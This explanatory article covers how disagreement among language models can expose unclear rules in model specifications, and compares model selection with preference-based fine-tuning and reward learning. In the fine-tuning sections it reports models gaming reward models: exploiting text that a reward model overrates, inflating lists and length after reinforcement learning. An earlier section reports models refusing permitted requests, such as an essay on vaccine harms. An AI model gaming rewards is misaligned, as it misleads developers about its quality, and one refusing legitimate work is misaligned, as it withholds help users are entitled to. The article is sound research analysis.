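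Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and an automatic process matched each real answer to a point on this scale. The disagreement score for a request $x$ and a set of models $M$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value divides them more:

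$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

Here $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$. The researchers counted a disagreement score of at least 1.5 as high. If four of five models score 5 and the fifth scores 1, the standard deviation is 1.6, so a single differing model can be enough to reach that threshold. In a subset of 300,000 distinct requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

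Zhang and colleagues next checked whether disagreement was a sign of faults in the rules. They used OpenAI's Model Spec, a document of principles, specific rules and examples, which they describe as the only detailed specification public at the time. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the full document and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. The table shows the majority verdicts on 1,000 requests of each kind, with "ambiguous" verdicts counted as failures.

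| Requests | All five comply | Some comply | None comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the last column because if five different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. In a further sample, the share of requests with no compliant answer rose from 0.7% where the OpenAI models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. Even where they disagreed most, about nine requests in ten had at least one compliant answer. Difficult requests could also produce more varied answers and more failures without any fault in the rules, so the claim that the rules are at fault depends heavily on the researchers' reading of examples.

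Some of those examples are convincing. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid helping with harm. If a request has both a research use and a dangerous use that the document doesn't list, a model can violate one of these principles whether it helps or refuses. In another case, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed all the answers, so the rules did not distinguish a useful refusal from an unhelpful one.

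A search for disagreement would miss failures that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, so their disagreement score was low. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals broke a rule about presenting any point of view, although the models may have been following another rule about factual accuracy.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. The judge o3 found this acceptable because nothing in the curriculum was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the rule on accuracy. If one judge's objection counts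 as a failure, the share of requests with no compliant answer rises from 9.7% to 49.4% where disagreement is highest.

These twelve models are not a candidate set in the strict sense. They come from different developers, were not all meant to follow the same document, and were not required to perform equally well. The five OpenAI models are closer to a candidate set, but they differ in size and design. A developer who wanted to know what the rules alone leave undecided would have to train several models on the same rules and compare them.

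### Reading one rule in twelve ways

He and colleagues kept the rules and the answers fixed and varied only the judge. They reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude as requirements, then had five openly available models judge whether answers from real chatbot conversations met them. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened on more than 85% of the conversations. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, as in query by committee, but on a scale where a unanimous panel scores 0 and an even split between two verdicts scores 1.

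Legal judges limit this kind of disagreement by agreeing on how to read a text. He et al. adapted twelve legal methods of interpretation into instructions for models, including a narrow one that stays close to the words and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. Without instructions, the five models mostly leaned towards the broad reading, though not for every rule. On the five rules with the most disagreement, giving all five models the same instruction usually made their verdicts more consistent. Many of the instructions improved consistency on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

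The researchers also tried rewriting the rules. One language model proposed ten new wordings at a time, and another judged conversations under each wording, once with each of the twelve instructions. The wording with the lowest average entropy went into the next round. A second version trained the rewriting model with the reward

$$r = (1-\beta)(1-\bar{D}) + \beta\,(1-\text{edit distance})$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average entropy, the edit distance measures how many characters changed on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how much small edits matter. The table gives shortened versions of the best rewrites, with their average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

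| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
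| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The verdicts became much more consistent, but the first three rewrites turn a duty into a prohibition. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a cake recipe "opposes" torture, but the recipe plainly doesn't condone torture, so the new rule is easier to apply to everyday conversations. However, if a user praised torture and the model changed the subject, the answer would arguably break the original rule and satisfy the new one. (The paper's discussion describes this change the other way round, but its lists of rules give it in this order.) Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, which suggests that a quick reading of two rules may not reveal how they differ in practice.

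The low entropy may also not carry over to other judges, because the researchers tested the rewrites with the same model and twelve instructions they had used to select them. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what a rule's writers intended.

It is also uncertain how well a panel of models predicts disagreement among people. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) tested a similar method on 20 university speech policies. For each policy, 30 Americans, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged whether it permitted or prohibited the conduct in 20 real campus controversies. A language model then made the same judgments while playing 30 people with different backgrounds. The ambiguity scores from the real and simulated judges had a rank correlation of 0.48. Asking a model to rate each policy's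 ambiguity directly worked much less well. Simulated judges can therefore help a developer decide which rules to show to people first, but they can't replace people's answers.

### Public input and decided cases

People can influence the rules. In an exercise described by He and colleagues, about 1,000 US adults submitted more than 1,100 statements for an Anthropic constitution and cast over 38,000 votes on them. One statement was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered out many conflicts, but some remained, such as between being as helpful as possible and avoiding harm.

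For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its existing Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the text in response to the disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports 80% agreement and a change to the guidelines on political content. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, OpenAI turned disagreements into proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as impractical or contrary to its principles.

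An agreement rate like this depends on the questions, since easy cases raise it and contested ones lower it. The survey also differs from the selection method because people's answers changed the document and did not pick a model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a framework for both training and evaluation, so a change to the text can reach later models. A survey of opinions cannot show whether the change affects their behaviour as intended.

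When a rule is unclear, its writers could decide particular cases instead of rewriting it, and use those decisions to guide later ones, as courts do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI alignment with legal reasoning. A judge reads the statute, looks at how earlier courts applied it, and extends the pattern to the new case, which makes the rule more precise. But Caputo notes that past decisions can support several extensions equally well, and the judge then has to choose by considering justice or policy. Like training data, decided cases can therefore fail to determine a single answer for new cases.

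Researchers could test this approach by training a model on human rulings about disputed requests and measuring its behaviour on new ones. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor He and colleagues did this. The nearest equivalent here is a small programming experiment in *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks* (Nandan and Kumar, 2025). Its system writes a program from an unclear description and suggests inputs for which the intended result may be in doubt. A person corrects the wrong results, and the system rewrites the program. In the experiment, the corrections followed an interpretation of the description that the researchers had chosen in advance.

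The system did well on some of the six introductory tasks and failed completely on others:

- One task was to find the first vowel in a text, and the intended reading was the first in vowel order, so "a" came before "e" wherever they stood. The suggested inputs ruled out 94% of the wrong readings on average, but they ruled out the most natural one, the first vowel to appear, in only 12% of runs. The system never produced the intended program in 100 runs.
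- Another task was to count the digits in a number, and the intended reading was to count each different digit once. The inputs separated the two readings every time, yet all 25 programs still counted every digit.

In the first task, nobody ruled on the case that mattered, and in the second, the model did not generalise from the rulings it received. The study used one model on tiny tasks, and newer models may well do better. Still, it shows why developers should test a model on new cases after giving it rulings.

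### When models agree on a contested reading

The methods described so far use disagreement between models as a sign that a rule is unclear. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn of "ambiguity collapse", in which models instead settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. For example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for depictions of "sex acts" because a state law prohibited books containing them. The phrase is open to interpretation, but a list of flagged titles can make one interpretation look like a fact.

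People and institutions also settle ambiguous terms, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. They object that a model's choice, unlike a court's or a school board's, usually comes without known decision-makers, stated reasons or a way to appeal, and can affect a very large number of users at once. If several models resolve a term in the same way, comparing their outputs will not reveal that there was a choice. This objection also applies to giving every judge the same reading instruction, because the judges may then agree on something that people still dispute.

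Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured a related effect in programming. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B tasks with unclear descriptions and asked each model for ten programs per task. If all ten behaved identically on the test inputs, the model had interpreted the task the same way each time. One task asked for the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number.

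For one benchmark of 378 simple tasks, the researchers used descriptions that others had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Depending on the model and the kind of change, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of these tasks, and on 23% to 55% of the tasks they were identical and wrong. Unclear descriptions produced more varied programs on average, so disagreement among the programs was still informative, but agreement was weak evidence that a description was clear.

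More samples can help. If another reading has probability $q$ each time the model answers, the chance that $k$ answers all miss it is $(1-q)^k$. With $k = 10$ and $q = 0.26$, this is about 5%, so the model could produce ten identical programs even if it follows a second reading about a quarter of the time. Ruling out readings with a probability above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for one run of the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More samples won't reveal the intended reading if the model never produces it.

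Clarifying questions had the same weakness. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, the system asked a question only when its ten programs differed, and another model, given the intended program, answered as the user. On the ambiguous tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. But on 23% of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking anything. When it did ask, it sometimes asked about a minor difference between two wrong programs.

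These results come from repeated answers by one model, and different models might have produced different readings. Programming tasks also have tests that define the right result, while contested moral terms do not. Even so, the results are another reason to show people a random sample of the requests on which the models agree.

### Revising the rule or selecting another model

After people review a disputed request, the right response depends on why the models disagreed. Sometimes the rule is clear to every reader and one model breaks it, so the developer can select a model that complies or retrain the one that doesn't. This may be the most common situation, since the judges passed some answers and failed others in 77% of the requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed. However, the judges were also models, and they often disagreed about what the rules meant, so people would need to check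 a sample of their verdicts.

If several answers comply with a rule but its writers want only one of them, the rule is incomplete. Selecting a model that happens to give the preferred answer would work for now, but nothing in the rule would make the next model do the same. In the home-school example, the writers could add a sentence on whether leaving out established science counts as inaccurate, or include the request as a worked example. They would then need to test the models again, because a new sentence can change answers to other requests.

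When two rules contradict each other, no choice of model can satisfy both. Whoever wrote the rules has to either rank them, as a constitution does when it puts federal law above state law, or write an exception.

Some rules are vague on purpose. A broad rule can cover situations that its writers did not foresee, and He and colleagues accept that reasonable people sometimes value this. Rule writers may also hope that vague wording will win wider support, but Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements did not attract more agreement from both sides in four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria. If the writers keep a rule vague, they still need to decide who settles disputed cases and how users can challenge those decisions.

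Before adopting a new wording, developers can test it on requests whose answers the authors have already settled. For the torture rule, these should include requests from a user who praises torture and from one who wants a recipe. If the new wording makes the judges more consistent but reverses a settled answer, it has changed the rule, and the authors should decide whether they want that change.

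## How does this differ from standard preference-based fine-tuning?

Developers of language models usually use human answers to train one model further, in a process called preference-based fine-tuning, rather than to choose between finished models. Fine-tuning can teach behaviour that no existing model shows, but it needs far more answers than selection does. It also optimises for what people prefer on average, which may not satisfy a stated specification.

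### The standard procedure

For a language model, the procedure has four steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a reward model, a network that scores answers, to give higher scores to the answers people picked.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

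Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this approach works for complex tasks. Participants compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. For language models, developers often build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

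Training the reward model requires a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because only the difference matters. Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

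A language model can also raise its score by writing strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore penalise it for moving away from the starting model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, KL measures how far its outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

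Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. If a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss, as Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, give it, is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other.

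### Five differences from selection

| | Preference-based fine-tuning | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | Pairs of outputs, usually from the model in training or an earlier version | Inputs from a target pool on which finished candidates disagree |
| Effect of an answer | Changes the parameters of a reward model or language model | Counts for or against each candidate |
| Answers needed | Hundreds or thousands for games and simulated robots, often tens of thousands for language models | 16 in most of the DivDis experiments |
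| Target | What the people who answered prefer on average | Correct outputs and a stated specification |
| Check of success | How often a judge prefers the new model's answers to the old model's | An audit against the specification on fresh examples |

In preference-based fine-tuning, a person's choice between two responses changes the reward model more when the model gave that choice a lower probability. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is that probability, so the strength is 0.1 for a choice given 90% probability and 0.9 for one given 10%. The same parameters determine all the scores, so each comparison also slightly shifts the scores of other responses. Selection leaves the candidate models unchanged. In the method of Durmazkeser and colleagues, for example, a reference answer only changes the estimated probability that each model is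 the best.

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Comparing these numbers directly with the 16 labels used for selection makes selection look more efficient than it is, because the DivDis heads had already learned to classify birds from thousands of labelled photographs.

The two methods also handle disagreement among people differently. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under Bradley-Terry, A's score is then higher than B's by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the objective above is highest when the new model writes A more often than B by a factor of $e^{0.85/\lambda}$. With λ = 0.1, that factor is nearly 5,000, so the new model almost always writes the answer that 70% prefer.

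A reward model also scores one answer at a time. An average of such scores cannot express a limit on the gap between two groups' error rates, because the gap depends on many outputs together. When choosing among trained models, the developer can measure each candidate's gap and reject those that exceed the limit.

Comparing a fine-tuned model's outputs with those of its starting version, the usual check of success, can miss serious damage. When Oh and colleagues trained small language models to be harmless, the trained models often won more than 90% of these comparisons, as scored by a weak reward model, but some lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy on general benchmarks. An audit against a specification avoids this problem only if the specification covers the abilities that might suffer. In *On Specification Data*, a 2025 conference talk, Booth presents evidence that even experts often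 write reward functions that fail to express their intent.

### One pair of answers with two possible reasons

Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. One answer gives the correct year, 1989, with two paragraphs of background, and the other just says "1991". Most people will pick the first answer, but the label doesn't show whether they picked it for being correct or for being long. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry training uses the choice without any record of which qualities led to it.

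Suppose a reward model adds $w_c$ points for a correct answer and $w_l$ points for a long one. If every correct answer in the data is long and every wrong one is short, the comparisons determine only the sum $w_c + w_l$. The table shows three reward models with the same sum and, for each, the predicted share of people who will choose the correct answer.

| Points for correct and for long | Long correct answer against short wrong one | Short correct answer against long wrong one |
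|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 and 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 and 2 | 88% | 12% |

The pair in the last column is a disputed example in the same sense as the cow in the desert, and it would separate these models. More pairs like the one about the Berlin Wall would not. Standard fine-tuning may include disputed pairs, but only by chance.

Length is an easy case because the developer can measure it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) covers a harder one, in which people don't fully attend to what they are comparing. In its model, the log-odds of choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$ are

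$$\beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

where $v_i$ is the value that answer $i$ has for the person, $\beta_{ij}$ is how much attention they pay, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first answer. If 73% of people choose $i$, the log-odds are 1. That could mean a difference in value of 1 with full attention, a difference of 2 with half the attention, or no difference at all and a default of 1. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the 73% more precise but never separates the three explanations. The developer needs other information, as in the robot study by Merker and colleagues, where naming a feature showed what people had been attending to.

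According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a developer also cannot learn from choices between two answers how preferences are distributed among annotators who differ. To learn that, the developer would need rankings of three or more answers.

### Equally accurate reward models that behave differently

Eisenstein and colleagues, including D'Amour and Heller from the 2020 work on underspecification, tested whether reward models are underspecified too. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

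The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they predicted which of two summaries people preferred with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For answers from an assistant, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation was 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning on summaries made their scores diverge further, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was small.

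Averaging several reward models helped. On summaries, the outputs that a single large reward model picked beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. With an average of five reward models from the same pretraining run this rose to 87.3%, and with five from different runs to 90%. (The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so these figures may be somewhat generous.)

Averaging the reward models' scores failed where all the models made the same mistake. In the human data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant answers contained lists, but after reinforcement learning roughly 50% did. Summaries doubled in length, although the ones people preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.

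Later work also found large differences between reward models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that when ten reward models shared a starting network and training data, the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. Some of this variance may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt doesn't change how it ranks the answers. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a reward model's overall benchmark score varied by about 0.011 across five random seeds, but its score on the part that tests subtle distinctions varied by 0.072.

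More data would reduce only some of this variation. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove what remains undetermined even with unlimited comparisons. In their setting, an agent earns a reward at each step, and people compare stretches of its behaviour.

- If people's choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly and they compare stretches of every length, the comparisons determine the reward for every step that is possible in that environment.
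- If people compare only complete runs, the developer could add a bonus for entering a room and take it back later in the run without changing any comparison.
- If people always choose the better run, without ever making a mistake, the comparisons show less than noisy ones do. They give the order of the runs but not the size of the differences, which the agent needs when it has to weigh risks.

This ambiguity is often harmless while the agent stays in the same environment, because the reward functions that fit the data usually lead to the same best behaviour. It can matter a great deal when the environment changes. For example, comparisons made in a building without stairs don't constrain the reward for going down stairs, so the learned reward for doing so could be anything. For rewards learned from demonstrations, Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise wherever an action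 has even slightly different consequences in the new environment.

The theorems concern idealised agents, but a similar problem arises with language models. Fine-tuning moves the model towards answers unlike the ones people compared, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that equally accurate reward models scored such answers differently.

### Asking about pairs on which reward models disagree

One response is to ask people about those answers, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) scores this disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of reward models that predict that people will prefer the first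 clip. A two-to-one split scores 0.22 and a unanimous prediction scores 0.

On some tasks, Christiano and colleagues got better results by choosing pairs at random than by using their selection rule. This test used labels computed from each task's true reward, so human error was not the cause. The researchers call their rule a crude approximation and suggest estimating how valuable each answer would be. Continuing to ask about the agent's latest behaviour was more clearly useful. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

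Using disagreement to choose which examples to label should help less in fine-tuning than in selection. A label on an input where all the candidates agree cannot affect which one is selected as most accurate, but in fine-tuning, a label on a pair where the reward models agree can still correct a mistake they share.

Later methods use more refined rules. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply Fisher information, a classical measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, to the last layer of the reward model. If two answers differ by $d$ on a single feature with weight $w$, one comparison provides information about $w$ equal to

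$$p(1-p)\,d^2, \qquad p = \sigma(wd)$$

With $w = 1$, this is 0.0025 for $d = 0.1$, 0.42 for $d = 2$ and 0.09 for $d = 6$. Choices between nearly identical answers are close to random, and choices between very different ones are predictable, so pairs with a moderate difference are the most useful. Shen and colleagues also found that comparing answers across different prompts made labelling considerably more efficient. This fits the point in *ResponseRank* (2025) that comparisons only relate the scores of the items they connect. If people only ever compare poems with poems and programs with programs, nothing shows how a poem's score should relate to a program's.

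*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reports some of the clearest savings in paid labels. The language model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are divided, the method pays for a label on a pair of answers; if they mostly agree, the ensemble supplies the label. The table gives the number of paid labels and the final score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an automatic judge to compare answers with those of a reference model and corrects for length. SEA is the closest earlier method.

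| Model | AERO | SEA | Ordinary online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 31,500 labels, 15.3% | 45,300 labels, 14.2% | 64,000 labels, 12.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27,300 labels, 11.7% | 45,300 labels, 11.5% | 64,000 labels, 8.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 18,300 labels, 44.4% | 27,300 labels, 44.4% | 38,400 labels, 40.5% |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and scored at least as well. Singhal and colleagues also tested a version that requested the same share of labels but chose the prompts at random. It did worse in all three runs, so choosing by disagreement helped. However, the requested labels came from another reward model whose choices were always consistent, not from people. The method can also miss the mistakes that Eisenstein and colleagues describe. If every reward model in the ensemble overrates lists, their votes will agree, and the ensemble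 will label the lists as better without requesting an outside label.

Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from choosing which questions to ask. They tested a method that picks the prompts on which the language model is least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. It did not consistently beat random choice in any setting, and each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long. Its one clear advantage was with Gemma-2B, where random choice sometimes ruined the model's general abilities and their method did not. These results don't contradict AERO's, since their method uses one model's uncertainty rather than disagreement between several models. But Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) also give reason for caution. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, they found that neither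 the informativeness nor the diversity of the chosen training examples was correlated with test performance.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, claims the largest saving in labels. It used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of standard fine-tuning on 200,000. The thousandfold saving it also mentions is an extrapolation to a million labels. The choice of questions accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, because the method also updated both models continuously and changed the training rule to keep performance from collapsing. A reward model simulated the human choices here too.

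Prompts with high disagreement may also simply be ones that produce longer answers, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group of prompts that are similar in other respects, including answer length.

### Changing the answers instead of the questions

Editing the answers can also make the reason for a choice clear. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes the problem as underspecification in the preference data and recommends pairs that differ in as few ways as possible. In the Berlin Wall example, the developer could take the long correct answer and change only the year, so that length wouldn't affect which version people chose.

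An edited pair, in which both answers are long but only one is correct, is better for training than for choosing between models. Comparing the two answers doesn't teach the reward model to favour length. But a reward model that scores only length would predict an even split, so one choice of the correct answer is weak evidence against it. That choice favours the model that scores only correctness by 0.88 to 0.5, or less than two to one. If the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long, the same choice favours that model by 0.88 to 0.12, or about seven to one. A developer who wants to know which reward model is right should therefore use pairs in which the longer answer is wrong.

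Even a clear preference does not show that the preferred answer is good. If a model's own answers already deserve 9 out of 10, training it towards an answer that deserves 8 over one that deserves 6 could make it worse. This matters in practice because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons.

### Which method suits which task

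Selection suits tasks where people can recognise the right output and at least one candidate model already produces it, such as classifying animals, tumours or toxic comments. It is also better than fine-tuning when the requirement is a fixed limit.

Fine-tuning is necessary when no candidate behaves as required. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Choosing among robots trained to run would not have produced a backflip, no matter how many questions people answered. Writing style is similar, because people can compare two drafts even if they can't say in advance what a good one looks like.

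The price of labels also matters. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated costs of about $36 for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing, so a complicated rule for choosing questions had little to offer. If doctors or lawyers have to make the comparisons, a method that needs a third fewer labels could easily pay for the extra computing.

The two approaches can also be combined. A developer could train several reward models from different pretraining runs, have each pick the best of 16 answers to the same prompts, and ask people to compare the picks wherever they differ. If the picks differ on half the prompts, as Eisenstein and colleagues found, 100 prompts would give about 50 useful questions. The developer would then use the reward model whose picks people chose most often, or average the best few. The reward models diverge further during reinforcement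 learning, so repeating the comparison on later outputs would make sense. This combination is plausible, but these papers don't test it. They average the reward models or train them further.

Selection can also follow fine-tuning, to choose among models fine-tuned from different seeds. If the final audit reveals a specific fault, such as long wrong answers, another round of fine-tuning could use edited pairs that isolate that fault.
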